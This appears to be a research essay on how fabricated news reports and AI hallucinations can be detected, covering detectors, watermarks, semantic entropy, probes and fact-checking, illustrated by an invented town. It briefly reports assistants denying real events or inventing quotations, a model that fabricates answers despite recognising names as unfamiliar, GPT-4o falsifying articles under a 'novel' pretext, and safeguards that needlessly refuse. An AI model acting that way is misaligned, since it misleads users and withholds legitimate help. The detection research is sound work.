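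Grok's answers about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, contained errors of both kinds. Before the fact check, Grok correctly answered that Prime Minister Keir Starmer had not banned Mamdani from the United Kingdom, but it attributed to Mamdani a remark about the country that he had not made. After the fact check, its answer omitted the false quotation but wrongly stated that Mamdani was not the mayor. Full Fact did not establish the cause, but Mamdani took office in January 2026, so the model most likely relied on training data from before then, even though newer pages were available.

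In July 2024, Meta's assistant denied that anyone had shot at Donald Trump at a campaign rally, according to techyes' *Meta blames hallucinations after its AI said Trump rally shooting didn’t happen*. Meta had at first kept the assistant from answering questions about the shooting, and the denials followed after Meta relaxed that restriction. When asked about an event after its training cutoff, a model should say that the event may be too recent for it to know about, but "that did not happen" is also a common reply to a surprising claim. Web search should prevent most such denials if the model runs a search and gives the new pages more weight than its training.

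Even with web search, a chatbot may fail to distinguish a real crisis from a hoax in the first hours, when few pages exist and either can rest on one or two reports. A chatbot that requires more evidence before treating a report as true will repeat fewer hoaxes but deny more real events.

Audits that use only false claims can't show whether a chatbot also denies real events. A program that answered "No, that is false" to every question would get a perfect score from NewsGuard and NPR, even though it would tell the residents of a burning town that there was no fire. A fairer test would mix false claims with true ones about events that are equally recent, surprising and thinly reported, and score the chatbot on both.

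## Can the text alone give an invented report away?

A resident who comes across a report on Dunmarrow's housing crisis may have only the text to go on. It is easy to confuse whether a machine wrote the report with whether it is true. The Bridgeton murder story was machine-written and false, but Germain made up his hot dog contest himself, and a language model can write an accurate weather report. Many studies test one question and then draw conclusions about the other.

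### Readers

In 2020, readers did little better than chance at telling whether a machine had written a short news article. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, they judged articles of about 200 words correctly 52 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. They were right 86 percent of the time on articles from a deliberately bad model.

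In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 918 judgments of short news texts from 154 people, who rated each text on one slider from human to machine and another from legitimate to fake. Average ratings of human and machine texts did not differ significantly on either slider. GPT-4's texts seemed far more human than any other model's, scoring 0.20 on a scale where 0 means definitely human, while the next most human-seeming model scored 0.44.

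That lead disappeared in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a larger study on the same platform, also by Loth, Kappes and Pahl. It reports 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, and all six models scored between 0.44 and 0.55. The study concludes that people cannot tell machine text from human text, but its evidence is weaker than its size suggests. About 98 percent of the texts were machine-written, which leaves roughly 46 judgments of human ones, too few to reliably detect a modest difference. The paper also says each person judged at least five texts, which would require at least 5,270 judgments, more than twice the number reported.

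Some people can recognize machine-written articles very well. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge articles, half of them machine-written. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 57 percent of the machine articles but also mislabeled 52 percent of the human ones, which made them about as accurate as readers in 2020. They still rated their certainty at 4 out of 5. Among five people who often used models for writing, the majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. They looked for overused words such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed that human reporters keep writing "says" where a model varies the verb. Individually they were less reliable. One of the five caught only 5 of 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none of the 30 that the same model wrote under instructions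 to sound human.

These experts judged authorship. Readers seem to have some ability to judge truth, but not much. In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) showed each of about 27,000 people in 27 European countries eight short items with pictures about the war in Ukraine. People rated 57 percent of the real items and 34 percent of the fake ones as mostly or completely real, so they were right about 62 percent of the time. They believed 47 percent of the items written by GPT-4o and 44 percent of those written by humans. Stefkovics and Gere conclude that people do not differentiate between human and AI news, but they did not ask participants who had written the items, so the result shows only that people found both about equally believable.

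*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarises an earlier experiment by Spitale and colleagues. The 697 participants could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users, but they were good at recognising false tweets, scoring 0.92 on those written by humans and 0.89 on GPT-3's.

Longer articles are harder to judge from the text alone. *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a university competition in which 110 people used language models to create 252 fake stories. The 84 judges judged fake stories correctly roughly 60 percent of the time.

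*A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela, 2025) tested whether local knowledge helps people detect fake news. In the study, 56 South Africans and 33 people from other countries rated ten true articles about South Africa and ten versions that GPT-4o had falsified after the researchers told it they were working on a novel. Ratings ran from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). The study reports how far the ratings were from the ideal, and these distances can be converted back into average ratings.

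| Participants | True articles | Falsified articles |
|---|---|---|
| South Africans | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| Others | 2.92 | 3.19 |

Both groups found the falsified articles slightly more credible than the true ones. The South Africans rated all the articles higher than the other group did, so they were better at judging true articles and worse at judging fakes. The sample is small, and knowing a country differs from knowing a town of 40,000 people. Still, the residents of Dunmarrow might not notice a false report about their own council.

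### Detectors of machine-written text

Some detectors, such as the commercial product Pangram, are trained classifiers. The developer collects texts by people, has language models write similar ones, and uses an algorithm to adjust the classifier until it separates the two groups. The classifier then gives each new text a score and labels it "AI" if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false accusations but more missed machine texts. Other detectors, such as Binoculars, use a language model to measure how predictable the wording is, because machine text tends to be more predictable than human text.

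Rewording can defeat the second type. In the freelancer study, Binoculars caught all 30 unaltered GPT-4o articles, 60 percent of the paraphrased ones and 7 percent of the articles that o1-pro had written to sound human. Pangram caught every article in the first two groups and 90 percent of those in the third.

By late 2026, the best detectors rarely made mistakes on texts that were wholly human or wholly machine-written. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram 4.1 and Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97 percent of fully machine-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but the results for Gemini, a competitor, are about as good. Detection was less reliable when a person supplied the ideas and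 a model wrote or edited the prose. In a smaller sample of such texts, the leading models detected the machine's part in 77 to 81 percent.

If a chatbot invents the Dunmarrow crisis and a reporter retells it in their own words, a detector of machine prose would correctly classify the article as human-written, but this would not reveal that the crisis was invented. Desai and colleagues also tested whether models could tell who came up with the ideas in a text. For stories that people had written from a model's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the machine origin 98 percent of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30 percent of the time. The test used fiction, so the rates may not apply to news. A model can also suggest an article about a real event, so tracing the idea to a model would not prove that the event was invented.

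Whether a machine wrote an article is a poor test of whether the article is true. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025. It labelled 5.2 percent as machine-written, 4.0 percent as mixed and the rest as human. The researchers then checked 100 machine-written and 100 human articles by hand. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong date, in 41 of the machine-written articles and 5 of the human ones.

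If these samples are representative, 10,000 such articles would include 524 machine-written ones, 215 of them with a false claim, and 9,085 human-written ones, 454 of them with a false claim. An editor who rejected every machine-written article would reject 309 without a false claim and still print about two thirds of the articles with one. That fraction is rough because it depends on just five human articles and leaves out the mixed ones. Machine authorship is still a good reason to check an article, since the machine-written ones were eight times as likely to contain a false claim.

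### Watermarks

A watermark in text is a hidden statistical pattern that software adds while the model is writing. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes its use in the web and app versions of Gemini as the first real-world deployment of a text watermark. Drawing on the accounts in *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) and *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026), one can describe it in four steps:

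1. The software combines the preceding tokens with a secret key to compute a seed, a number that looks random but that anyone with the key can compute again.
2. It draws candidates for the next token according to the model's usual probabilities. A tournament of three rounds needs eight candidates.
3. The seed determines whether a candidate gets a 0 or a 1 in each round. Candidates meet in pairs, a 1 beats a 0, and chance decides ties.
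4. The software adds the winner to the text and starts again.

After "Rents in Dunmarrow", both "rose" and "climbed" may be likely. The tournament might pick "climbed", and no reader would notice.

To look for the watermark, someone with the key recomputes the zeros and ones for the tokens in a text. In unmarked text they behave like coin flips, as *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) explains, while marked text contains too many ones. *TextSeal* (2026) gives a standard score for the excess:

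z = (S − N·μ₀) / (σ₀·√N)

N is the number of tokens, S is their total score, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of a single token's score in unmarked text. In a simplified version where a coin flip gives each token a score of 0 or 1, both are 0.5. If the watermark raises the share of ones to 55 percent, a post of 100 tokens has z = (55 − 50)/5 = 1, and an unmarked text would score at least that high about 18 percent of the time. An article of 900 tokens has z = (495 − 450)/15 = 3, which an unmarked text would reach about 0.15 percent of the time. Short posts are therefore much harder to identify than full articles.

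A hoaxer can avoid watermarks by using a model that doesn't add them. Google developed the SynthID-Text watermark, but *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* found no trace of it in Gemini's developer interface in 2024. Rewriting the text also weakens a watermark. If each seed depends on the previous four tokens, replacing one token changes the zeros and ones for that token and the next four.

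A strong watermark is good evidence that a particular company's model wrote the text, but detecting it doesn't involve checking whether rents in Dunmarrow actually climbed. The absence of a watermark is even less informative, because the text could have come from a person, an unmarked model, or a marked model whose output was thoroughly rewritten.

### Classifiers trained on fake news

A fake-news classifier is meant to judge whether an article is true. Its developer collects articles that fact-checkers have judged true or false, and an algorithm learns which words and stylistic features are more common in the false ones. The program then scores a new article by its resemblance to the two groups. It does not check whether the event happened, so it works only if false articles read differently from true ones.

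Language models reduce that difference. Rodrigues, Sturm and Pinheiro (2026), in *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content*, tested a misinformation classifier on Portuguese news. It correctly classified 93 percent of the human texts but only 75 percent of those by GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. The models' fake news contained over 80 percent less internet slang and 33 to 51 percent less angry language than human fake news. A classifier that treats slang and anger as signs of fake news would have little basis for flagging a calm report on the council's housing figures. This probably explains part of the drop, although the study did not isolate the cause.

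### Which fakes escape detection?

Language models can also detect fake news, and they have an advantage over a classifier that judges the text alone because they can compare an article with facts from their training. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, tested how much this helps. They took claims that the fact-checking website Snopes had rated true or false and had language models turn them into 6,798 fake news articles using six strategies. They then used other prompts to refine the articles, for example by adding true facts or invented experts. Finally, they had eleven detector set-ups classify each article as real or fake.

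The table shows the percentage of fakes that three of the detectors caught, for articles refined in successive rounds. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash used a medium level of reasoning.

| How the fake was made | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding a false statement | 29.2 | 87.6 | 94.7 |
| Writing on a topic, with no facts supplied | 10.4 | 67.4 | 91.5 |
| Inventing new context for a claim | 1.6 | 56.5 | 78.1 |
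| Imitating an existing article | 12.4 | 63.7 | 74.9 |
| Changing small details of a true claim | 1.6 | 51.7 | 66.0 |
| Pairing a true claim with the wrong context | 1.8 | 47.3 | 65.8 |

GPT-4o did poorly against every strategy, catching fewer than 2 percent of the fakes in three of the six groups. The two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini, caught most of the articles built on a false statement, but GPT-5.1 missed about half of those that altered a detail or misplaced a true claim, and Gemini missed a third. Adding true facts or adjusting the style made fakes harder to catch. Adding invented authorities was less effective, probably because a made-up expert gives the detector another claim to flag.

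Wang and colleagues write that reasoning improves detection, mainly for obvious fabrications, but their figures only partly support this. With more reasoning, Gemini improved on all six strategies, with its largest gain, from 66.6 to 78.1 percent, on invented context. GPT-5.1 improved on three and got worse on the other three.

An invented crisis in Dunmarrow most resembles the expanded false statements, but 95 percent is probably too high for it. The false statements came from Snopes, so the rebuttals may have been in a detector's training data. When Gemini was right, it relied mostly on spotting wrong facts and names, and it would have few facts about Dunmarrow to check against. GPT-5.1 also did relatively poorly on local news.

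Everything in the test was false, as in the NewsGuard and NPR audits, so the scores don't show how often a detector rejects true articles, which an editor would also need to know. The newer models may be better at recognising fakes, more likely to label any news article false, or both.

### When most articles are genuine

Fabricated reports are usually a small minority, so a detector's false alarms can outnumber its correct ones. Suppose, using made-up rates, that 2 percent of 10,000 articles are fabricated, and that a detector catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 180 fabricated articles and 490 genuine ones. Similarly, a safeguard against false premises can refuse more requests needlessly than it catches false premises.

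| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Genuine | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms are correct, or about 27 percent. In general, if b is the share of articles that are fabricated, c the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of genuine articles that it flags, then

share of alarms that are correct = b·c / (b·c + (1 − b)·f)

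The result depends heavily on b, the share of articles that are fabricated. If b were 0.2 percent, the same detector would flag 18 fabricated articles and 499 genuine ones out of 10,000, so 3.5 percent of its alarms would be correct. If b were 2 percent, f, the share of genuine articles wrongly flagged, would have to fall from 5 to about 1.8 percent for half the alarms to be correct.

How useful such a detector is depends on what people do with the articles it flags. A platform that deleted them all would remove 490 genuine reports along with 180 fabricated ones. A newsroom that checked them against outside evidence would have 670 articles to examine instead of 10,000, and would still see nine out of ten of the fabricated ones.

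## Can the model's own uncertainty show that it is inventing?

Someone who can question the model that wrote about Dunmarrow has more evidence than the finished text alone. A model that has learned a fact will usually repeat it when asked again, while one that is guessing will often give a different answer. The three titles a chatbot gave for one dissertation and the changing missile stories in the GDELT Project's six runs were both signs of guessing.

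### Comparing repeated answers

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) turned this idea into an automatic check. They had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and then 20 more versions of each with more randomness. Another model checked whether each version supported each sentence of the original passage. A sentence's score was the share of versions that did not support it, so a sentence supported by only three of the 20 would score 0.85, a strong sign of invention.

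Human annotators found errors in 73 percent of the sentences, so a check that flagged sentences at random would have been right 73 percent of the time. SelfCheckGPT was right about 93 percent of the sentences it flagged, averaged over all possible cut-offs. The best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities reached 88 percent. Using four extra versions worked almost as well as using 20. GPT-3 is obsolete and current models make far fewer errors, but later methods still use the same idea.

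Comparing answers word for word would exaggerate the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published a method in Nature that compares meanings instead:

1. Ask the model the same question several times in separate runs. They used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgment.
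3. Work out the share of answers in each group, and compute the entropy of these shares.

If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p_c · ln p_c

The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. The version shown here only counts answers, so it also works when a company hides those probabilities. It performed about as well as the standard version.

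Suppose someone asks a model ten times what caused Dunmarrow's 2026 housing crisis, and the answers fall into four groups.

| Cause given | Answers | p | −p · ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Kestrel Lane flats closed | 4 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| Investors bought up rented homes | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| A new factory drew workers to the town | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| A flood damaged homes by the river | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
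| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.280 |

The entropy is about 1.28 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers were identical and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten were different.

The entropy measures only disagreement about the question asked. All ten answers in the table assume there was a crisis, so if the question had been whether there was one, they would form a single group with an entropy of 0.

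Answers can also disagree without being invented. A real housing crisis usually has several causes, so ten different answers could all be right. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested methods of this kind on GPT-5.4 and found that they worked best when missing knowledge was the only source of uncertainty. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of answers by reliability and 0 is no better than chance, one method's score fell from 0.745 to 0.385 when the questions added other sources of uncertainty. Questions with a single short answer, such as who the housing director is, are therefore a better test than questions about causes.

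Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.79, meaning a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79 percent of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and entropy over exact wordings gave 0.69.

They checked longer texts one claim at a time. They split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, 45 of them false. They then had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. The same procedure would suit a report on Dunmarrow, since it would test the official's name, the date and the number of households separately.

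### Choosing a threshold

A developer has to decide how high the entropy must be before the software warns the user, runs a search or abstains. A lower threshold catches more inventions but also flags more correct answers. To choose a threshold, the developer needs test questions that have known answers and resemble those users will ask, including some about events that never happened.

The table shows made-up results for a detector about as good as the one Farquhar and colleagues tested, applied to 100 wrong and 100 right answers. The last three columns add up the penalties for missed wrong answers and false alarms.

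| Threshold | Wrong answers caught | Right answers flagged | Cost if both mistakes cost 1 | Cost if a miss costs 3 | Cost if a false alarm costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 85 | 40 | 55 | 85 | 135 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 18 | 48 | 108 | 84 |
| 1.2 | 40 | 5 | 65 | 185 | 75 |

A newsroom worried about printing an invented event should choose a threshold of 0.4, while 1.2 might suit a product whose users can easily check the answers. If wrong answers are rarer than in the test, false alarms matter more and the best threshold rises. Alansari and Luqman list sensitivity to the threshold as a main weakness of uncertainty-based methods.

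Chance also affects the score. A model that gives the same answer 80 percent of the time will give it ten times in a row in about 11 percent of tests (0.8¹⁰), and the entropy will then be 0.

### Reading the internal states

Repeated sampling is slow and takes a lot of computing power because the model has to write everything several times. A probe avoids this repetition. It is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states, the long lists of numbers that the network computes for each token. Some features in these states respond to whether a name is familiar, and a probe could use them to help detect invention.

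Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. They collected long answers full of details, and had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for each detail and label it as supported or not. The simplest probe then learned a weight for each number in the internal state h, and computed

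p = σ(w · h + b)

where w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is the estimated probability that the token belongs to an invented detail. A name made of several tokens gets the highest score among them.

This simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long factual answers by Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long texts. A more elaborate probe, which also adds small trainable parts to the model, reached 0.90. The gap was wider (0.91 to 0.60) on medical answers, a subject left out of training.

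The probe would be less useful in practice than these figures suggest. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of genuine details, the best probe caught 72 percent of the invented ones in the long factual answers. In an article with 50 genuine details and ten invented ones, it would catch about seven of the inventions, miss three, and wrongly flag five genuine details. When Obeso and colleagues used probes to make models abstain from short factual questions, reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. They concluded that the method was not yet reliable enough for products.

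The probe also looks for invented details, but an invented event may contain none. If a false report on Dunmarrow named only the real council, a real street and a real landlord, each name would pass, because only the connections between them would be false. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limit, although their probes sometimes flagged whole false claims.

Probes also tended to do better than repeated sampling in tests from 2026, but the margin varied. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, averaged over its question-answering datasets.

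| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states in words | 68.5 | 63.0 | 61.9 | 64.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT, counting contradictions | 73.7 | 69.8 | 62.6 | 62.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 62.5 | 66.0 | 59.0 | 58.7 |
| Token probabilities of a single answer | 76.0 | 71.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| SAPLMA, a probe | 81.0 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 74.0 |

Semantic entropy did much worse here than in the Nature study. Li and colleagues used five samples instead of ten, and their datasets included multiple-choice questions and questions about a supplied text, which probably explains part of the difference. The probe also had the advantage of being trained on labelled answers to the same kinds of questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that a similar classifier lost accuracy when the new questions differed from its training data, so a probe trained on trivia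 might do worse on local news. On summaries, no method exceeded 70 percent on any of the four models, which is a discouraging result for checking summaries of council minutes.

A model can also have a clear internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and invent an answer anyway. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, about made-up things such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe on the model's internal states separated made-up names from real ones perfectly. In a related test, the model still invented answers to about 70 percent of the questions about made-up things. Pushing its internal states along the direction that best separated the two groups made it invent more. Most of the names were obviously fake, so the perfect score would not carry over to a plausible invented crisis. The result still suggests that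 developers should use a probe to stop or flag a reply rather than rely on the model to act on the signal itself.

### When the answers agree on a falsehood

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, meaning those that change from one run to the next. It can't catch an invention that the model repeats every time.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated these two kinds of error by drawing 15 extra answers to each question. When the wrong answers varied, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. When they all had the same meaning, it fell to between 0.36 and 0.54, roughly chance. Probes trained on the same dataset also did worse on the consistent errors, but still reached 0.75 to 0.86. Larger models made fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the consistent ones, so repeated questioning would catch a smaller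 share of a larger model's mistakes. The models tested are from 2024, and the trend may not have continued.

Common misconceptions cause the same problem, because a model can learn them from many pages. On a benchmark of such misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

Common misconceptions about Dunmarrow are unlikely, but a model may still have a default story. Asked ten times what caused a housing crisis there, it could answer "rising rents and too few new homes" every time. The agreement would then come from reports about other places, not from knowledge of the town. Names, dates and figures have no such default, which is another reason to ask about them.

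Asking a different model can help detect invented answers. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated one wrong answer. Tan and colleagues also improved their probes by adding the internal states of a second model that read the same answer. A second model is probably less useful for general questions about the Dunmarrow crisis, because both models have read similar articles about housing.

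Answers can also agree because the prompt supplied the details. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that was asked for a total in dollars. When the prompt added an irrelevant fact about where the seller was born, the model replied that the total could not be determined. When the prompt added a made-up price of $3, the model used it without comment and answered $42. The example does not involve repeated sampling, but if a user writes that 1,140 households lost their homes when Kestrel Lane closed and then asks what happened, ten answers may well repeat the closure and the figure. A false web page has the same effect if the model finds it in every search. A user who wants to test a claim should leave its details out of the question and start a new chat each time, so that the model doesn't see its earlier answers.

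### True events that look uncertain

If a model never learned about a real crisis in Dunmarrow, its answers about the causes would vary just as much as if the crisis had never happened. High entropy in those answers therefore shows that the model's account is unreliable, but it is not evidence of whether the crisis happened.

Probes have the same difficulty. In the test by Galeone and colleagues, the internal states separated well-known real things from obscure real ones with an AUROC of 0.993, almost as well as they separated real things from made-up ones. The signal seems to track how familiar something is to the model rather than whether it exists. The way probes are trained can add to the problem. Obeso and colleagues counted a detail as invented if the web search found too little information to decide, so a real housing director who rarely appears online could have been labeled as invented.

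A high score is therefore a good reason to look for outside evidence, but a poor reason to tell residents that nothing happened.

### Closed models and ordered falsehoods

Outsiders can't train probes on the most widely used models because the companies don't publish the models' internal states. *Why Don't You Know?* notes that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 don't provide token probabilities either. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which tracks internal states through long reasoning, acknowledges that its method can't be applied directly to such models. The companies could run probes in their own products, but the published results come mostly from small, freely downloadable models, so it is unclear how well probes would work on the best current ones.

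There are two partial workarounds when a closed model's internal states can't be read. One is to feed its answer into an open model and probe that model's internal states instead. This could work because the probes of Obeso and colleagues did nearly as well on text by other models, with an AUROC typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The other is to train a separate program to estimate whether an answer is correct without using internal states. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained one on the answers of seven models. It reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new answers from the same models and also transferred to 13 others.

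A program that judges text from the outside may learn the wrong signal, as classifiers of finished articles often do. In *Lost in Speech*, Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on genuine news and machine-altered versions in English, Russian and Kazakh. One detector flagged 35 percent of true Russian articles, and 100 percent after a model reworded them without changing the facts. Pinocchio should be less prone to this error because both the right and the wrong answers in its training came from models.

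These methods are of little use against a hoaxer who asks a model for a report on Dunmarrow's housing crisis. If the hoaxer supplies the cause, the date and the official's name, every version will agree, and the entropy will be close to 0. The versions will differ if the hoaxer leaves those details open, but so would ten drafts of a novel's chapter. In both cases the model is following an instruction, and its uncertainty about what to write has little to do with whether the event happened. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude cases in which a model systematically misleads the user, because they think these involve a different mechanism and need a different remedy.

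Readers of the published article usually can't question the model that wrote it. They could ask another chatbot about the crisis ten times, but the answers would show only what it had learned about Dunmarrow or found in a search, possibly the hoaxer's own article.

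## How can one check whether a reported event happened?

Neither the wording of a report on Dunmarrow's housing crisis nor the uncertainty of the model that wrote it can settle whether the crisis happened. For that, someone has to look for traces the crisis would have left elsewhere. A checker can work in this order:

1. Split the report into single claims, each of which could be false while the rest are true.
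2. Pick out the claims that would have left a record, and work out who would hold it.
3. Look for first-hand records, and for sources that depend neither on the report nor on each other.
4. Trace each quotation to a recording, a transcript or the speaker, and each name to a list or an office that would know the person.
5. Judge each claim, then judge the event.

### The Dunmarrow report, claim by claim

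The table applies the first four steps to the constructed report.

| Claim | Where to look | What the record could show |
|---|---|---|
| The crisis began in March 2026 | Local newspaper's archive, February to June | Articles from the time would be good evidence of a crisis. Their absence would count against one, unless the archive has gaps. |
| The Kestrel Lane flats closed | Map, property register, closure notices | If there is no Kestrel Lane, the claim is false. If there is, the register gives an owner to call, but not whether anyone lives there. |
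| 1,140 households lost their homes | Council's count of homeless households | A steady count would contradict the figure, although families who moved in with relatives may not appear in it. |
| Rents rose 38 percent in six months | Official rent statistics | They could contradict the figure if they cover the town and not just the county. They may come out months late. |
| A public meeting took place on April 14 | Council calendar and minutes | They could rule out a council meeting, but not one that tenants organised. |
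| Ines Hallorby is housing director | Staff list for April 2026 | A complete list without her name refutes the claim. Today's list doesn't, because she could have left. |
| Hallorby spoke the quoted words | Minutes, a recording, Hallorby herself | A recording could confirm the words. |

Simple arithmetic can help check a report before anyone searches an archive. If a report says that 1,140 families in a town of 40,000 lost their homes at once, that is about one household in fifteen, since the town would have about 17,400 households at 2.3 people each. The local newspaper would have covered a loss that large for weeks.

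Suppose the checker finds Kestrel Lane on the map, but no Hallorby on the April staff list, no meeting in the calendar and no article about a closure. The count of homeless households rose from 61 to 64. The staff list refutes the claim about Hallorby, and the count makes the figure of 1,140 very hard to believe. The checker can fairly conclude that no crisis of the kind described took place, but not that Dunmarrow had no housing problems, because none of these records could establish that.

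### Reasoning from silence

The verdict on Dunmarrow rests partly on articles that the checker did not find. As with the murder in Bridgeton, their absence counts for more the more surely a real event would have left a trace. The result also depends on how likely the event seemed before the search. If p is that earlier probability and u the chance that a real event would leave no trace, the probability after an empty search is

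P(event | nothing found) = p·u / (p·u + 1 − p)

Suppose the event is as likely to have happened as not before the search, so p is 0.5. If a national disaster would go unreported 2 percent of the time, which is a generous estimate, an empty search lowers the probability that it happened to 0.02/1.02, or about 2 percent. If a village dispute would go unreported 60 percent of the time, the probability falls only to 0.6/1.6, or about 37 percent. An empty search is therefore strong evidence against the disaster but only weak evidence against the dispute.

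| Probability before the search | After silence, if 2% of such events go unreported | After silence, if 60% go unreported |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 6% |
| 50% | 2% | 37% |
| 90% | 15% | 84% |

Several records that don't mention an event are stronger evidence against it than one, but only if they could fail separately. Suppose the newspaper would miss a real crisis 30 percent of the time, the council minutes 40 percent and the housing count 50 percent. If these failures were independent, all three would miss it 6 percent of the time, and finding no mention in any of them would lower the probability that the crisis happened from 50 percent to about 6 percent. But if the newspaper's reporter relies on the minutes and the count, the records may tend to miss the same events. In the worst case, all three would miss the crisis 30 percent of the time, and the probability would fall only to 23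 percent.

The absence of any record is stronger evidence against a precise claim than against a vague one. The loss of 1,140 households' homes would almost certainly be recorded, so u is small. A report of "growing pressure on housing" could be true without leaving any record, so it is much harder to refute.

A search can also miss evidence that exists. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), people checked machine-written biographies against Wikipedia. A checker marked the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper Românul as unsupported because Arbore's page doesn't mention it, although the newspaper's page does. In Dunmarrow, someone who searched the archive for "housing crisis" could similarly miss an article headlined "Tenants told to leave".

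### Copied reports

If the search finds reports of the crisis, some may be copies of others, so the checker has to work out how many independent sources there are.

Suppose five websites report the Dunmarrow crisis, and each report is three times as likely to exist if the crisis happened as if it didn't. If all five reporters investigated separately, the odds that it happened rise by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, and a probability of 50 percent becomes 99.6 percent. If four of them copied the first, the factor is only 3, and the probability becomes 75 percent. In a data void, a search may find only copies of a single false page.

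Comparing the facts in different reports is now a safer way to detect copying than comparing their wording, because a language model can reword a story in seconds, as in the Gansu case. Two reporters who attended the same meeting will usually quote different people and may disagree about how many attended. If every website has the same figure, official and single quotation, they probably share a source, and the checker should look for the earliest version.

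### How automated checkers work

An automated fact-checker extracts claims from a text, searches for pages about each one, compares the claim with what it found and gives a verdict, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early version for text by language models. It splits a reply into atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each, and checks them against a chosen source:

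score = supported atomic facts / all atomic facts

A system's score is the average over the replies in which it gave an answer. Min and colleagues first had people check the systems' biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia, at about $4 per biography. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5 percent. ChatGPT's score fell from 80 percent for the best-known people to 16 percent for the most obscure. The researchers then automated the checking, and their program estimated a system's overall score with an error of less than 2 percent. This doesn't show that the program judges single claims as accurately, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

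These models are obsolete, but FActScore's assumption that all facts matter equally is still a problem. A report with 19 true facts about Dunmarrow's streets and council and one false statement that the town had a housing crisis would score 95 percent.

SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024. SAFE used GPT-3.5 as its language model and Google searches as its source, according to *HalluLens* (2025). Searching Google lets a checker cover subjects that Wikipedia doesn't, such as recent local events, but also exposes it to false pages.

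### VEX-Bench

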